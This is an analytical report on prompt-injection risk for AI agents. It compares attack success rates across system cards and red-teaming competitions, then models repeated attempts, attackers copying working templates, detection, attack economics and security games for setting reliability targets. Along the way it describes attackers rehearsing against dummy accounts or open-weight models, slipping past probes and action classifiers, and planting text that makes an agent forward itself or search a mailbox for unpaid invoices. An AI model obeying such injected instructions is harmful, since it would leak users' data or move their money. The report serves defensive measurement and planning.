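| Coding | Probes | 0.18%, 4 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.25%, 1 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
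| Browser | None | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Browser | Auto mode | 0%, 0 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |

Probes inspect what the agent's tools return, such as a web page or a file, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

The attackers differed from test to test. The competition rows come from a static test that replays 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. In the coding and computer use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan called Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. For computer use, it optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios. For coding, it had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. The coding test is therefore only partly adaptive, and an attacker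 that had practised on Opus 5 might have had a success rate above 0.56%. The browser attacks came from professional testers, who had 10 attempts per scenario.

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every row, often by a factor of about 10. How good the result looks still depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test without safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of 8,000 attempts, but succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. In the computer use test, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one scenario. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average doesn't describe any of the 14. With so few scenarios, the result also depends heavily on which ones the testers included.

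The browser result, zero broken scenarios out of 129, received the most attention. Auto mode also cut Opus 4.8 from 81 broken scenarios to one, so most of the protection in this test came from the safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* therefore gives the model too much credit when it takes the zero as a sign that a major security flaw might be gone. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses the probes but does not always use auto mode. Neither browser row measures the probes without auto mode, which is the setup people rely on when they run Cowork with auto mode off.

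Anthropic calls the browser evaluation adaptive, but its description does not establish that the testers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that being able to do so would matter a lot. Whether zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be enough for a given use is a separate statistical question.

### Newer models and other companies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes the model as more resistant to injection. The improvement apparently extends to cheaper models, since *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Fable 5.2 followed in November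 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table is already some months behind the company's newest models.

The Opus 5.5 card warns, however, that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. These appear to be instructions in text that a user pastes into a message. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted text in user messages among the ways the model differs from Opus 5.

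A user might copy a supplier's email into a chat and ask for a summary. Any instruction hidden in the email would then arrive as part of the user's own message, and the model could mistake it for the user's request. The Opus 5 card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and its probes inspect those results. A model could improve on every test that fits that definition while getting worse at resisting the same instructions in pasted text.

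For OpenAI, the most useful figures also come from the Opus 5 card, because Anthropic ran the competition attacks on other companies' models. Within 15 tries, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, compared with 20.8% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. The lowest rate for any non-Anthropic model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. A single try against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 tries.

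Google's models are harder to rank. Anthropic tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same attacks but warned that the result wasn't directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model. In the earlier replay by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the successful attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Google seems to have made progress between those two models, though Opus 4.5's rate in the same replay was 2.5%.

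### Six rates for one model

Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates how much an attack success rate depends on the test, because several groups published figures for it within a few months. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers another Gray Swan benchmark, which used attacks described as very strong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports Anthropic's own figure for browser use.

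| What the testers counted for Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Competition, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Browser use, Anthropic's test | 1% |
| Successful competition attacks, replayed | 2.5% |
| Other Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Competition, per scenario | 35% |
| Other Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 63% |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The lowest averages over many clumsy attempts, while the 2.5% figure covers only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. In the last two rows, the attacker gets repeated attempts. A company that wanted to look good could therefore quote the first row as honestly as a rival could quote the last.

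Even attack success rates from one company can mislead when they come from different tests. Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 1% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in July 2026. A harder test and a difference in safeguards are more likely explanations for the increase than a collapse in security. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic's post and the source of the 1% figure, credits improvements in both the model and the safeguards around it, whereas the 31.5% is for the model alone. With auto mode, Opus 4.8's rate was 0.08%.

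Attack success rates depend as much on the type of work as on the model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the later Opus 5 test, so a different result in one scenario would move either percentage by about seven points.

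The same setting can also raise the attack success rate in one test and lower it in another. In the coding test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with thinking and 17.44% without. In the browser test, the success rate was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without. Most models in the Gray Swan competition ran with thinking turned off, while the comparison in the Opus 5 card had it turned on, so anyone combining the two sources would be comparing settings as well as companies.

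Attack success rates are also hard to compare between companies. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This would favour the other companies, so it can't explain Claude's lead, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Gray Swan also gives participating developers the successful attacks on their own models. If a developer trains on these attacks, its next model will probably improve more against similar attacks than against unfamiliar ones.

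Developers also change their tests, for good reasons. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The replacement is more informative, but readers can no longer follow one measure from the oldest models to the newest. Developers also often omit the companion measure, performance on ordinary tasks. The injection results in the Opus 5 card have no column for it, so readers can't tell how often auto mode blocks an action that the user wanted.

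### How realistic are the attackers?

Anthropic describes the threat model in its adaptive tests as "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises against the same scenarios used for scoring and gets up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually can't do either, because they don't know which tools an agent has or what the user has asked it to do, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice. This suggests that the adaptive rates overstate how often real attacks would succeed. The injections that Google found on the web were mostly crude, which gives this view some support.

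An attacker's ignorance of the target protects some products more than others. A company that builds its own agent with private tools can keep some details secret. But anyone can subscribe to a consumer browser agent, set up a dummy account and practise on it, and their failed attempts won't necessarily alert the eventual victim. Some attacks also need very little knowledge of the target. As Anthropic points out, hostile text on one public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

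The tests also limit attackers. Participants in the Gray Swan competition controlled only one piece of text and had one turn to succeed, so they couldn't build trust over several messages. The browser testers had only 10 attempts per scenario. For earlier models, Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for attacking the latest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out. An adaptive rate can therefore overstate how often a typical attacker would succeed and still understate how often the best one would.

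Fixed sets of attacks tend to understate an agent's vulnerability, because developers can study the published attacks and train against them, so measured success rates fall towards zero over time. Anthropic warns that such sets "can provide a false sense of security". They can also overstate the vulnerability if the attacks are stronger than any the agent will meet. Fixed sets are still useful for detecting when a model has got worse and for estimating how an agent will handle crude, untargeted attacks. For an agent that can move money or read confidential mail, it is safer to plan around the adaptive success rate per scenario, because an attacker with that much to gain has reason to keep revising the attack.

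## How does risk grow when attackers can try again and copy what works?

Testers set the number of attempts in advance, but real attackers can keep trying, and sending another email takes little effort. If every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects the next, a short formula converts the attack success rate per attempt into the chance that at least one attempt works. Published tests show that real agents don't meet these conditions. Most scenarios are safer than the formula predicts, and a few are much more dangerous than the average suggests.

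### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
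| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

If an attacker makes k independent tries, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is roughly k × p when that product is well below 1, so twice as many tries mean about twice the risk. After 1/p tries, such as 100 tries at a success rate of 1%, the chance is about 63%. A developer who cuts the success rate per try tenfold gains almost nothing if the attacker responds by trying ten times as often.

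### Fifteen successes in one scenario

In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, the success rate per attempt (p) was 0.56%, and each scenario faced 200 attempts (k). The formula gives a 67% chance of at least one success per scenario, so attacks should have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13 (32.5%). There were about 45 successes in total, or three to four for each of those 13 scenarios. Repeated successes in the same scenario raise p without increasing the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeds.

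Other tests show the same gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five attack tasks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If the attempts had been independent and every task equally easy, it would have been almost exactly 100%. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder gives a success rate of 33.6% within 10 attempts, not far below the 38% that the formula predicts, but the gap is wide by 100 attempts.

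| Test | Rate per attempt | Tries | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |

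The computer use test is the extreme case, since all 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, 14 times the average. The browser test was similar. Attacks succeeded in only 11 of 129 scenarios, but roughly 43% of attempts in those 11 succeeded.

Clustering protects users against an attacker who knows nothing about the agent. Suppose an attacker picks one of the 14 computer use scenarios at random and makes 10 attempts at it. The chance of picking the weak scenario is 1 in 14. Each attempt there has a 7.5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of 10 succeeds is 54%, and the attacker's overall chance is about 4%. An attacker who already knows which scenario is weak has a 54% chance with 10 attempts and about 90% with 30. Real attackers can't control what a user asks for, but they can choose which kind of task to target, where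 to put their text and which action to request.

Safeguards may leave a weak scenario in place. Anthropic ran the computer use test on Opus 5 in four configurations, with and without thinking and with and without probes. In each configuration, attacks succeeded in exactly one scenario, and the success rate in that scenario ranged from about 3.5% to 7.5% across configurations. Anthropic doesn't say whether it was the same scenario every time, but if it was, neither thinking nor probes eliminated the weakness.

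The clustering probably has two causes. Some scenarios may be weak against many different texts. The automated attacker also learns from its results, so once it finds a text that works, it can submit close variants and succeed again. In that case, the 15 successes might come from one discovery. We can't tell these explanations apart from the published totals, but under either one, an attacker who has had time to practise has an advantage.

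### Why success rises slowly at first and then keeps rising

Most research on large numbers of tries concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) used many random variations of each harmful request and counted a request as successful if any variation got through. Success rose with the number of tries, roughly following a power law. Once most requests have succeeded, each tenfold increase in tries therefore shrinks the share that have not succeeded by about the same factor. If that factor is 2 and 20% of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries, about 10% remain after 1,000 tries and about 5% after 10,000. The simple formula would predict that only 1 request in 10 million remains after 1,000 tries.

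Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They studied attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful prompts and found that the formula works well for each individual prompt. The average behaves differently because p varies widely between prompts. The easy prompts succeed within a few tries, so further progress depends on the hardest ones, where p may be 1 in 10,000 or less.

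They also proved that, for large k and under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means that more prompts are very hard to break, and the average rises more slowly. There was no such group of hard prompts for one small model, Llama 3 8B. Every prompt succeeded within the tries allowed, and the average rose faster than a power law.

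A tester who can run only 100 tries per prompt might want to estimate the risk at 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that measuring a separate p for each prompt and putting each one into the formula gave estimates that were off by 12 percentage points on average and almost always too low. In one case the method predicted 65% when the true figure was 88%. If all 100 tries on a prompt fail, its measured p is zero, so the method predicts that no number of tries will succeed, although the true rate may be 1 in 500.

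Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a smooth curve, to the success rates across prompts. This allows for prompts whose rates are too low to show up in 100 tries, and it cut the average error to 1.7 points. In the Opus 5 coding test, the scenarios where all 200 attempts failed may likewise include some where an attack would succeed at attempt 500 or 5,000. Treating all of those scenarios as safe therefore understates the risk, but putting one overall average into the formula exaggerates it.

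The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that changed the text at random and one that used a trained attack model. The random changes succeeded less often on the first try but had overtaken the trained model by the 15th, so a developer who tested only one try would have focused on the wrong threat.

Researchers still dispute how far these curves can be extended. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. There is also less evidence from agents than from jailbreaks, since few agent tests go beyond 200 attempts per scenario.

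### Attackers copy the best text

Attackers who share or reuse their work need only one text that works, and the best text in a large collection is usually much more likely to work than the typical one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each request, rescaled these probabilities, and fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample. They then extended the line to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set was to get a harmful answer.

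Forecasts based on 900 requests estimated the risk among up to 90,000, and 86% of them were within a factor of 10 of the true value. These forecasts are useful but rough, and they assume attackers don't adapt. An attacker who studies the responses may find an effective attack much sooner than random sampling would.

Copying an attack that has already worked can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. In the Gray Swan competition, only 0.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed a selection of successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, and the attacks worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Someone who copies a successful attack against Opus 4.5 therefore has a success rate about 100 times that 0.5% average, at least in the scenario where the attack first worked.

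Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply around the time someone discovered a template that worked widely. All 63 successful attacks that used the simulation template came from one participant.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such templates may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, a company that splits its work between agents from two developers gets less protection than it might expect, because the same template could hijack both.

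### A thousand hijacks in one day

Copying also changes when failures happen. An attacker who puts a working text on a popular page needs only one attempt to expose every agent that opens the page to the attack.

Suppose 100,000 agents open a page with hostile text, and the attack success rate is 1%. If the attack succeeds or fails on each agent independently, the page causes about 1,000 hijacks, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that all the agents run on the same model and respond identically, and that 1 hostile text in 100 works on it. Then 99 pages out of 100 cause no hijacks and the remaining one causes 100,000, so the average is still 1,000 per page. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because their users give them different tasks and a model's output varies even when its input doesn't.

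In the all-or-nothing case, a developer who tests 50 hostile pages and sees no hijacks has learned little, because this would happen about 60% of the time even though the average is 1,000 hijacks per page.

The same number of hijacks can do more harm when they happen all at once. Suppose two agent services each average one hijack a day over 1,000 days, but the first has one every day and the second has all 1,000 on a single day. If each developer needs a week to notice and fix the problem, the first service has about seven victims and the second has 1,000. The second developer also has to help all its victims at once, while banks and employers deal with a sudden surge in bad payments or leaked files. If the attacker's text tells each assistant to forward it to the user's contacts, the number of victims can keep growing before anyone responds.

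A low, steady rate of hijacks is better than a sudden burst only if someone notices it. A thousand complaints in a day are hard to miss, but one well-hidden hijack a day could continue for years. In the competition, most attacks had to leave the user no sign that anything was wrong, and participants still produced 8,648 successful attacks.

### When failed attempts give the attacker away

A developer could object that these calculations assume an attacker can keep trying without limit or consequence. In practice, people or filters may notice failed attempts, the service can limit them, and the developer can patch the weakness they reveal. This objection is sound when an attacker repeatedly targets one account. Fifty strange emails from the same sender are likely to attract attention, and the provider can block the sender long before attempt 200. The attacker may also learn nothing from a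 failure, because the agent's responses go to the user.

Detection reduces the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, which ends the attack. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying has a p / (p + (1 − p)d) chance of succeeding before being exposed.

| Success rate per attempt | If 5% of failures expose the attacker | If 50% do |
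|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, a typical attempt | 9% | 1% |
| 7.5%, a known weak scenario | 62% | 14% |
| 50%, a proven text | 95% | 67% |

Without detection, every figure would eventually approach 100%. Even modest detection is therefore valuable against an attacker who is guessing, but it does little against one who starts with a text that has worked before and will probably succeed on the first or second try. Limits on the number of tries work similarly. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that a limit made stronger models considerably harder to jailbreak but had little effect on weaker ones.

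If attackers can test attacks on their own copy of the agent, such as a dummy account with the same service, they can send the victim only the text that worked. An alarm that counts failures per account then never goes off.

One set of tests suggests that attackers can rehearse an attack elsewhere and succeed without knowing the details of the target agent's surroundings. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on other tasks in the same office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones would resist attacks much better.

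The model an attacker practises on matters more. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. Among attacks taken from other models, only those that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a close relative of Opus 4.5, worked more than 10% of the time. An attacker trying to hijack a strong model therefore does best to practise on that model or another in its family.

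If a model runs only on its developer's servers, attackers have to test their attacks there, where the developer may notice. An account whose agent reads thousands of hostile emails and almost nothing else should stand out, although an attacker can spread the tests over many accounts, and honest security researchers produce similar traffic. Once an attack text is circulating, the developer can also block it for all users at once, which may stop exact copies but not necessarily reworded versions. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, attackers can test on their own computers without the developer seeing any failed attempts.

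## How is a tolerable loss turned into a reliability target?

A developer can set a reliability target by deciding how much loss it can accept, then calculating the attack success rate that would keep losses within that amount. The arithmetic is simple if the number of attacks stays the same, but that number will probably change, because an agent that is easy to hijack gives attackers a reason to send more hostile items.

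### One hijack a year

The expected loss over a period is the product of four quantities:

expected loss = items read × base rate × attack success rate × damage per success

The first three give the number of hijacks. The attack success rate must be per attempt, since each hostile item counts as one attempt. Solving for it gives the target:

attack success rate = tolerable loss / (items read × base rate × damage per success)

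In the worked example, the email assistant reads 10 million messages a day and meets 36,500 attacks a year. Suppose the average hijack causes $10,000 of damage and the developer can accept a loss of $10,000 a year. The developer can then accept one hijack a year, so the assistant may obey at most 1 in 36,500 attacks, or about 0.003%. If the average hijack caused only $500 of damage, the developer could accept 20 a year, and the target would loosen to 1 in 1,825.

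Both targets are stricter than most published results. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5 obeyed 1 in 500 (0.2%) of a fixed set of competition attacks. At that rate, the assistant would be hijacked 73 times a year.

If hijacks happen independently and average one a year, about 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more.

Any error in the base rate changes the target by the same factor. If attacks grow a hundredfold, the assistant encounters 3.65 million a year, and the target tightens to 1 in 3.65 million. A difference this large is plausible, because published measurements of hostile content differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

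### Attackers prefer valuable victims

The rule has the same form as "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence", a formula used in several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect against terrorists. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) explains why such methods can be a poor guide to allocating defensive spending. One problem is that the terms can be correlated, which a product of averages doesn't account for.

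Suppose the assistant has 100,000 users who each receive 100 messages a day. A hijack costs $50,000 if the user can approve company payments, which 1% can, and $100 otherwise. The average cost per hijack is $599 if attackers pick their victims at random. If they instead send half their messages to users who can approve payments, the average rises to $25,050. The expected loss is then about 42 times as high, even though the base rate and the attack success rate are unchanged.

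SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's recommended alternative, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. To do this for an agent, a developer needs some idea of what an attack costs the attacker and what it earns.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money will keep going only if the average gain exceeds the cost. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, stresses that the average must include failed attempts, and that the cost must include finding victims and turning access into cash. For a single attempt, the condition is:

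attack success rate × gain per success > cost per attempt

If a message costs $0.001 to send and a successful one earns $500, the attack loses money when fewer than 1 in 500,000 messages succeed. The target of 1 in 36,500 is far too lenient to make the attack unprofitable. At that rate, attackers would still earn about 1.4 cents per message, almost 14 times their cost. More attackers would have reason to join in, and the assumption of 100 attacks a day would no longer hold.

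The break-even rate depends heavily on the cost per attempt, which varies widely. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) cites a spam campaign that earned $2,800 from 350 million emails. If it only broke even, each email cost $0.000008. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage of $7.25 could reach only 386 people. Generating a hostile item with a language model falls in between, at under $0.01 according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that trade shares.

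| Type of attack | Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate for a $500 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | $0.000008 | 1 in 62.5 million |
| Assumed cost in the example | $0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Text from a language model | $0.01 | 1 in 50,000 |
| An hour of a person's work | $7.25 | 1 in 69 |

A 0.5% success rate would discourage someone who spends an hour on each attempt, but it would be far too high to discourage someone who uses a language model.

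### Weaker agents attract more attacks

The profit condition means that the base rate depends partly on the agent. Suppose attackers send 100 hostile messages a day to an assistant that obeys 0.01% of them, and that the number they send rises in proportion to the success rate:

| Attack success rate | Hijacks a year if attacks stay at 100 a day | Hijacks a year if attacks rise in proportion |
|---|---|---|
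| 0.01% | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 0.1% | 36.5 | 365 |
| 1% | 365 | 36,500 |

Under this assumption, an assistant that is ten times as easy to hijack suffers 100 times as many hijacks. The real relationship is unknown and unlikely to be this smooth. Attackers may ignore an agent for months, then send huge numbers of messages once someone finds a profitable method and others copy it.

A developer therefore can't use today's low base rate to justify a lenient target, just as a bank with few robberies can't conclude that it doesn't need its vault. Today's rate also comes from a period when attacking agents was difficult and brought little reward. Google notes that, until recently, AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. It expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers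 are using AI to cut their own costs.

### The channel an attacker would choose

A developer can assume that attackers will choose the part of an agent where they can do best, instead of predicting the number of attacks on each part. Security games are a mathematical way to plan for such attackers. Milind Tambe and other researchers developed them for places such as airports and ports, where a defender has too few guards to protect every target all the time.

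*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic model. The defender first commits to guarding each target with a certain probability. The attacker observes these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender therefore chooses the probabilities that give it the best outcome after the attacker responds.

In their example, a defender has two guards for four targets. An attacker who chooses the most valuable target gains 10 points if it is unguarded and loses 5 if it is guarded. If the defender guards every target half the time, the attacker can expect 2.5 points from this target and zero or less from the others. The attacker therefore chooses it, and the defender loses 6 points on average. Under the best plan, the defender guards the most valuable target about two-thirds of the time, two others half the time and the last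 a third of the time. The attacker can then expect about zero points from any target.

Developers are in a similar position, because they release an agent with certain defences and attackers can then practise on it. A worst-case target applies the same reasoning to channels, meaning the routes by which hostile text reaches the agent. For every channel:

attack success rate × damage per success ≤ limit per attempt

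The limit comes from the tolerable loss and the threat model. If a developer can accept a loss of $10,000 a year, and the threat model allows a determined attacker 10,000 attempts in that time, the limit is $1 per attempt. An agent with three channels might look like this:

| Channel | Share of attacks today | Attack success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
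| Web pages | 90% | 0.5% | $100 | $0.50 |
| Email | 9% | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 |
| Shared files | 1% | 0.02% | $50,000 | $10 |

Averaged over today's attacks, the expected damage is $0.73 per attempt, which is within the limit. But an attacker who uses only shared files causes an expected $10 of damage per attempt, even though that channel has the lowest success rate. To meet the worst-case target, the developer must cut the success rate to 0.002% for shared files and 0.05% for email. Web pages already meet the target, so further work on them would not help meet it.

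The table uses the damage to the victim because a developer rarely knows what an attacker stands to gain. This is usually the cautious choice. A thief can't gain more money than the victim loses, and a vandal who deletes files may gain nothing while doing great damage. One exception is an attacker who uses someone's agent to send spam, which may earn money while doing little harm to the agent's owner.

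Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out two weaknesses of security games: attackers may not study the defences, and defenders generally don't know exactly what attackers value. They proved that the first weakness often doesn't matter. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover only some of them, the best plan against an attacker who watches is also a sound plan against one who doesn't.

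That result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once. This is a serious limitation for agents because one hostile text can reach thousands of them, and an attacker can use email and shared files on the same day. A limit on each channel doesn't limit the total damage, so the developer also needs to consider how much damage one text could do across all users.

### Where the missing attacks went

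The profit calculation implies that assistants should receive far more hostile mail than they do. At a success rate of 1%, a message that costs a tenth of a cent would earn $5 on average, so attackers should already be flooding every assistant. Herley makes a similar point about spam, saying that if attacks really cost nothing, we would have to explain why there is so little of it.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain a similar puzzle about ordinary internet users. One survey found that 90% of people shared passwords between accounts, yet estimates suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. They argued that a mass attack has to be profitable across everyone it targets, and most possible attacks aren't.

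They give the example of a bank account with $100 in it and the owner's dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. If these traits are independent, the attack opens an average of one account per million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and share the money, so each earns an average of one millionth of a dollar per person attacked.

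An attack can also fail to appear because criminals have an easier option. Researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without its PIN. Criminals had little need for it, because European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN protection. Agents may likewise face fewer attacks for now, if tricking people still pays better than tricking their agents.

Banks stop much of the remaining fraud. Florêncio and Herley account for this in their profit formula by multiplying the attacker's gain by the chance that nobody intervenes. If a bank blocks or reverses nine out of ten fraudulent payments, the break-even success rate in the email example rises from 2 to 20 in a million. Herley adds that thieves often depend on "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used only once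 or twice, so the number of mules limits theft more than the number of stolen passwords does.

The true cost of attacking an agent may therefore be well above $0.001, and the average gain well below $500. If an attempt cost 5 cents and a success earned $5, attacks would be profitable only if more than 1% of them succeeded. Many current agents would already be poor targets, and the effort to meet a target of 1 in 3.65 million would be mostly wasted.

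### Demands that no evidence can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives another reason to be wary of very strict targets, because no observation can show that such a target was unnecessary. Suppose an expert says that an agent is insecure unless it obeys fewer than 1 attack in 3.65 million. If a weaker agent then works for years without a hijack, the expert can reply that the right attacker hasn't arrived yet. New attacks give people reasons to add precautions, but nothing gives them a reason to remove one, so useless ones accumulate.

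Experts called it necessary to choose a different strong password for every account, although this is only sufficient for security and nobody could do it. The practice protects a user's other accounts when thieves break into one, but Herley cites a calculation that following it for 100 accounts would require memorising as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that seeing none counts against it. The claim that weaker agents attract more attacks needs a similar test, since its supporters could always say that the attacks are yet to come. A developer could predict that, of two agents with similar users and powers, the one on which attacks succeed ten times as often will receive at least twice as many attacks within a year. If both receive the same number, the developer should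 give less weight to the feedback.

Such comparisons need a lot of data when attacks are rare. Herley estimates that if an attack harms one user in a million each year, a test of any defence would have to follow millions of users for several years.

A claim that a defence is sufficient is easier to refute. If a developer says that no hijack can cost a user more than $500, a single larger loss disproves the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends refining security claims through such counterexamples, as scientists do with theories. A worst-case limit is therefore more useful for stating what the agent can withstand than for predicting that the worst attack will come.

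Herley's argument is also weaker when one failure would be ruinous. He accepts that neglecting any defence may be an unacceptable risk for very high-value targets. A company that couldn't survive the theft of its main account can justify defending it without proof that someone will attempt the theft.

### Why agents may lose this protection

Florêncio and Herley limit their explanation to attackers who want money and don't care whom they take it from. They explicitly exclude people who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and those who want something from a particular person. This leaves out many of the attacks that agents face. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web seemed intended to disrupt AI systems, and such attacks don't have to earn money.

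Even against attackers who want money, agents lack some of the conditions that protect people, including diversity. Florêncio and Herley argue that everyone can be careless as long as people are careless in different ways, because no single trick then works on enough of them to be profitable. But agents that run on the same model share many of its weaknesses, so a single trick can work on many of them.

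Another protection is the difficulty of finding good victims. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success per 20 attempts. According to *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. Hostile text could make an agent with mailbox access do this sorting for the attacker, by telling it to look for unpaid invoices and act only if it finds one.

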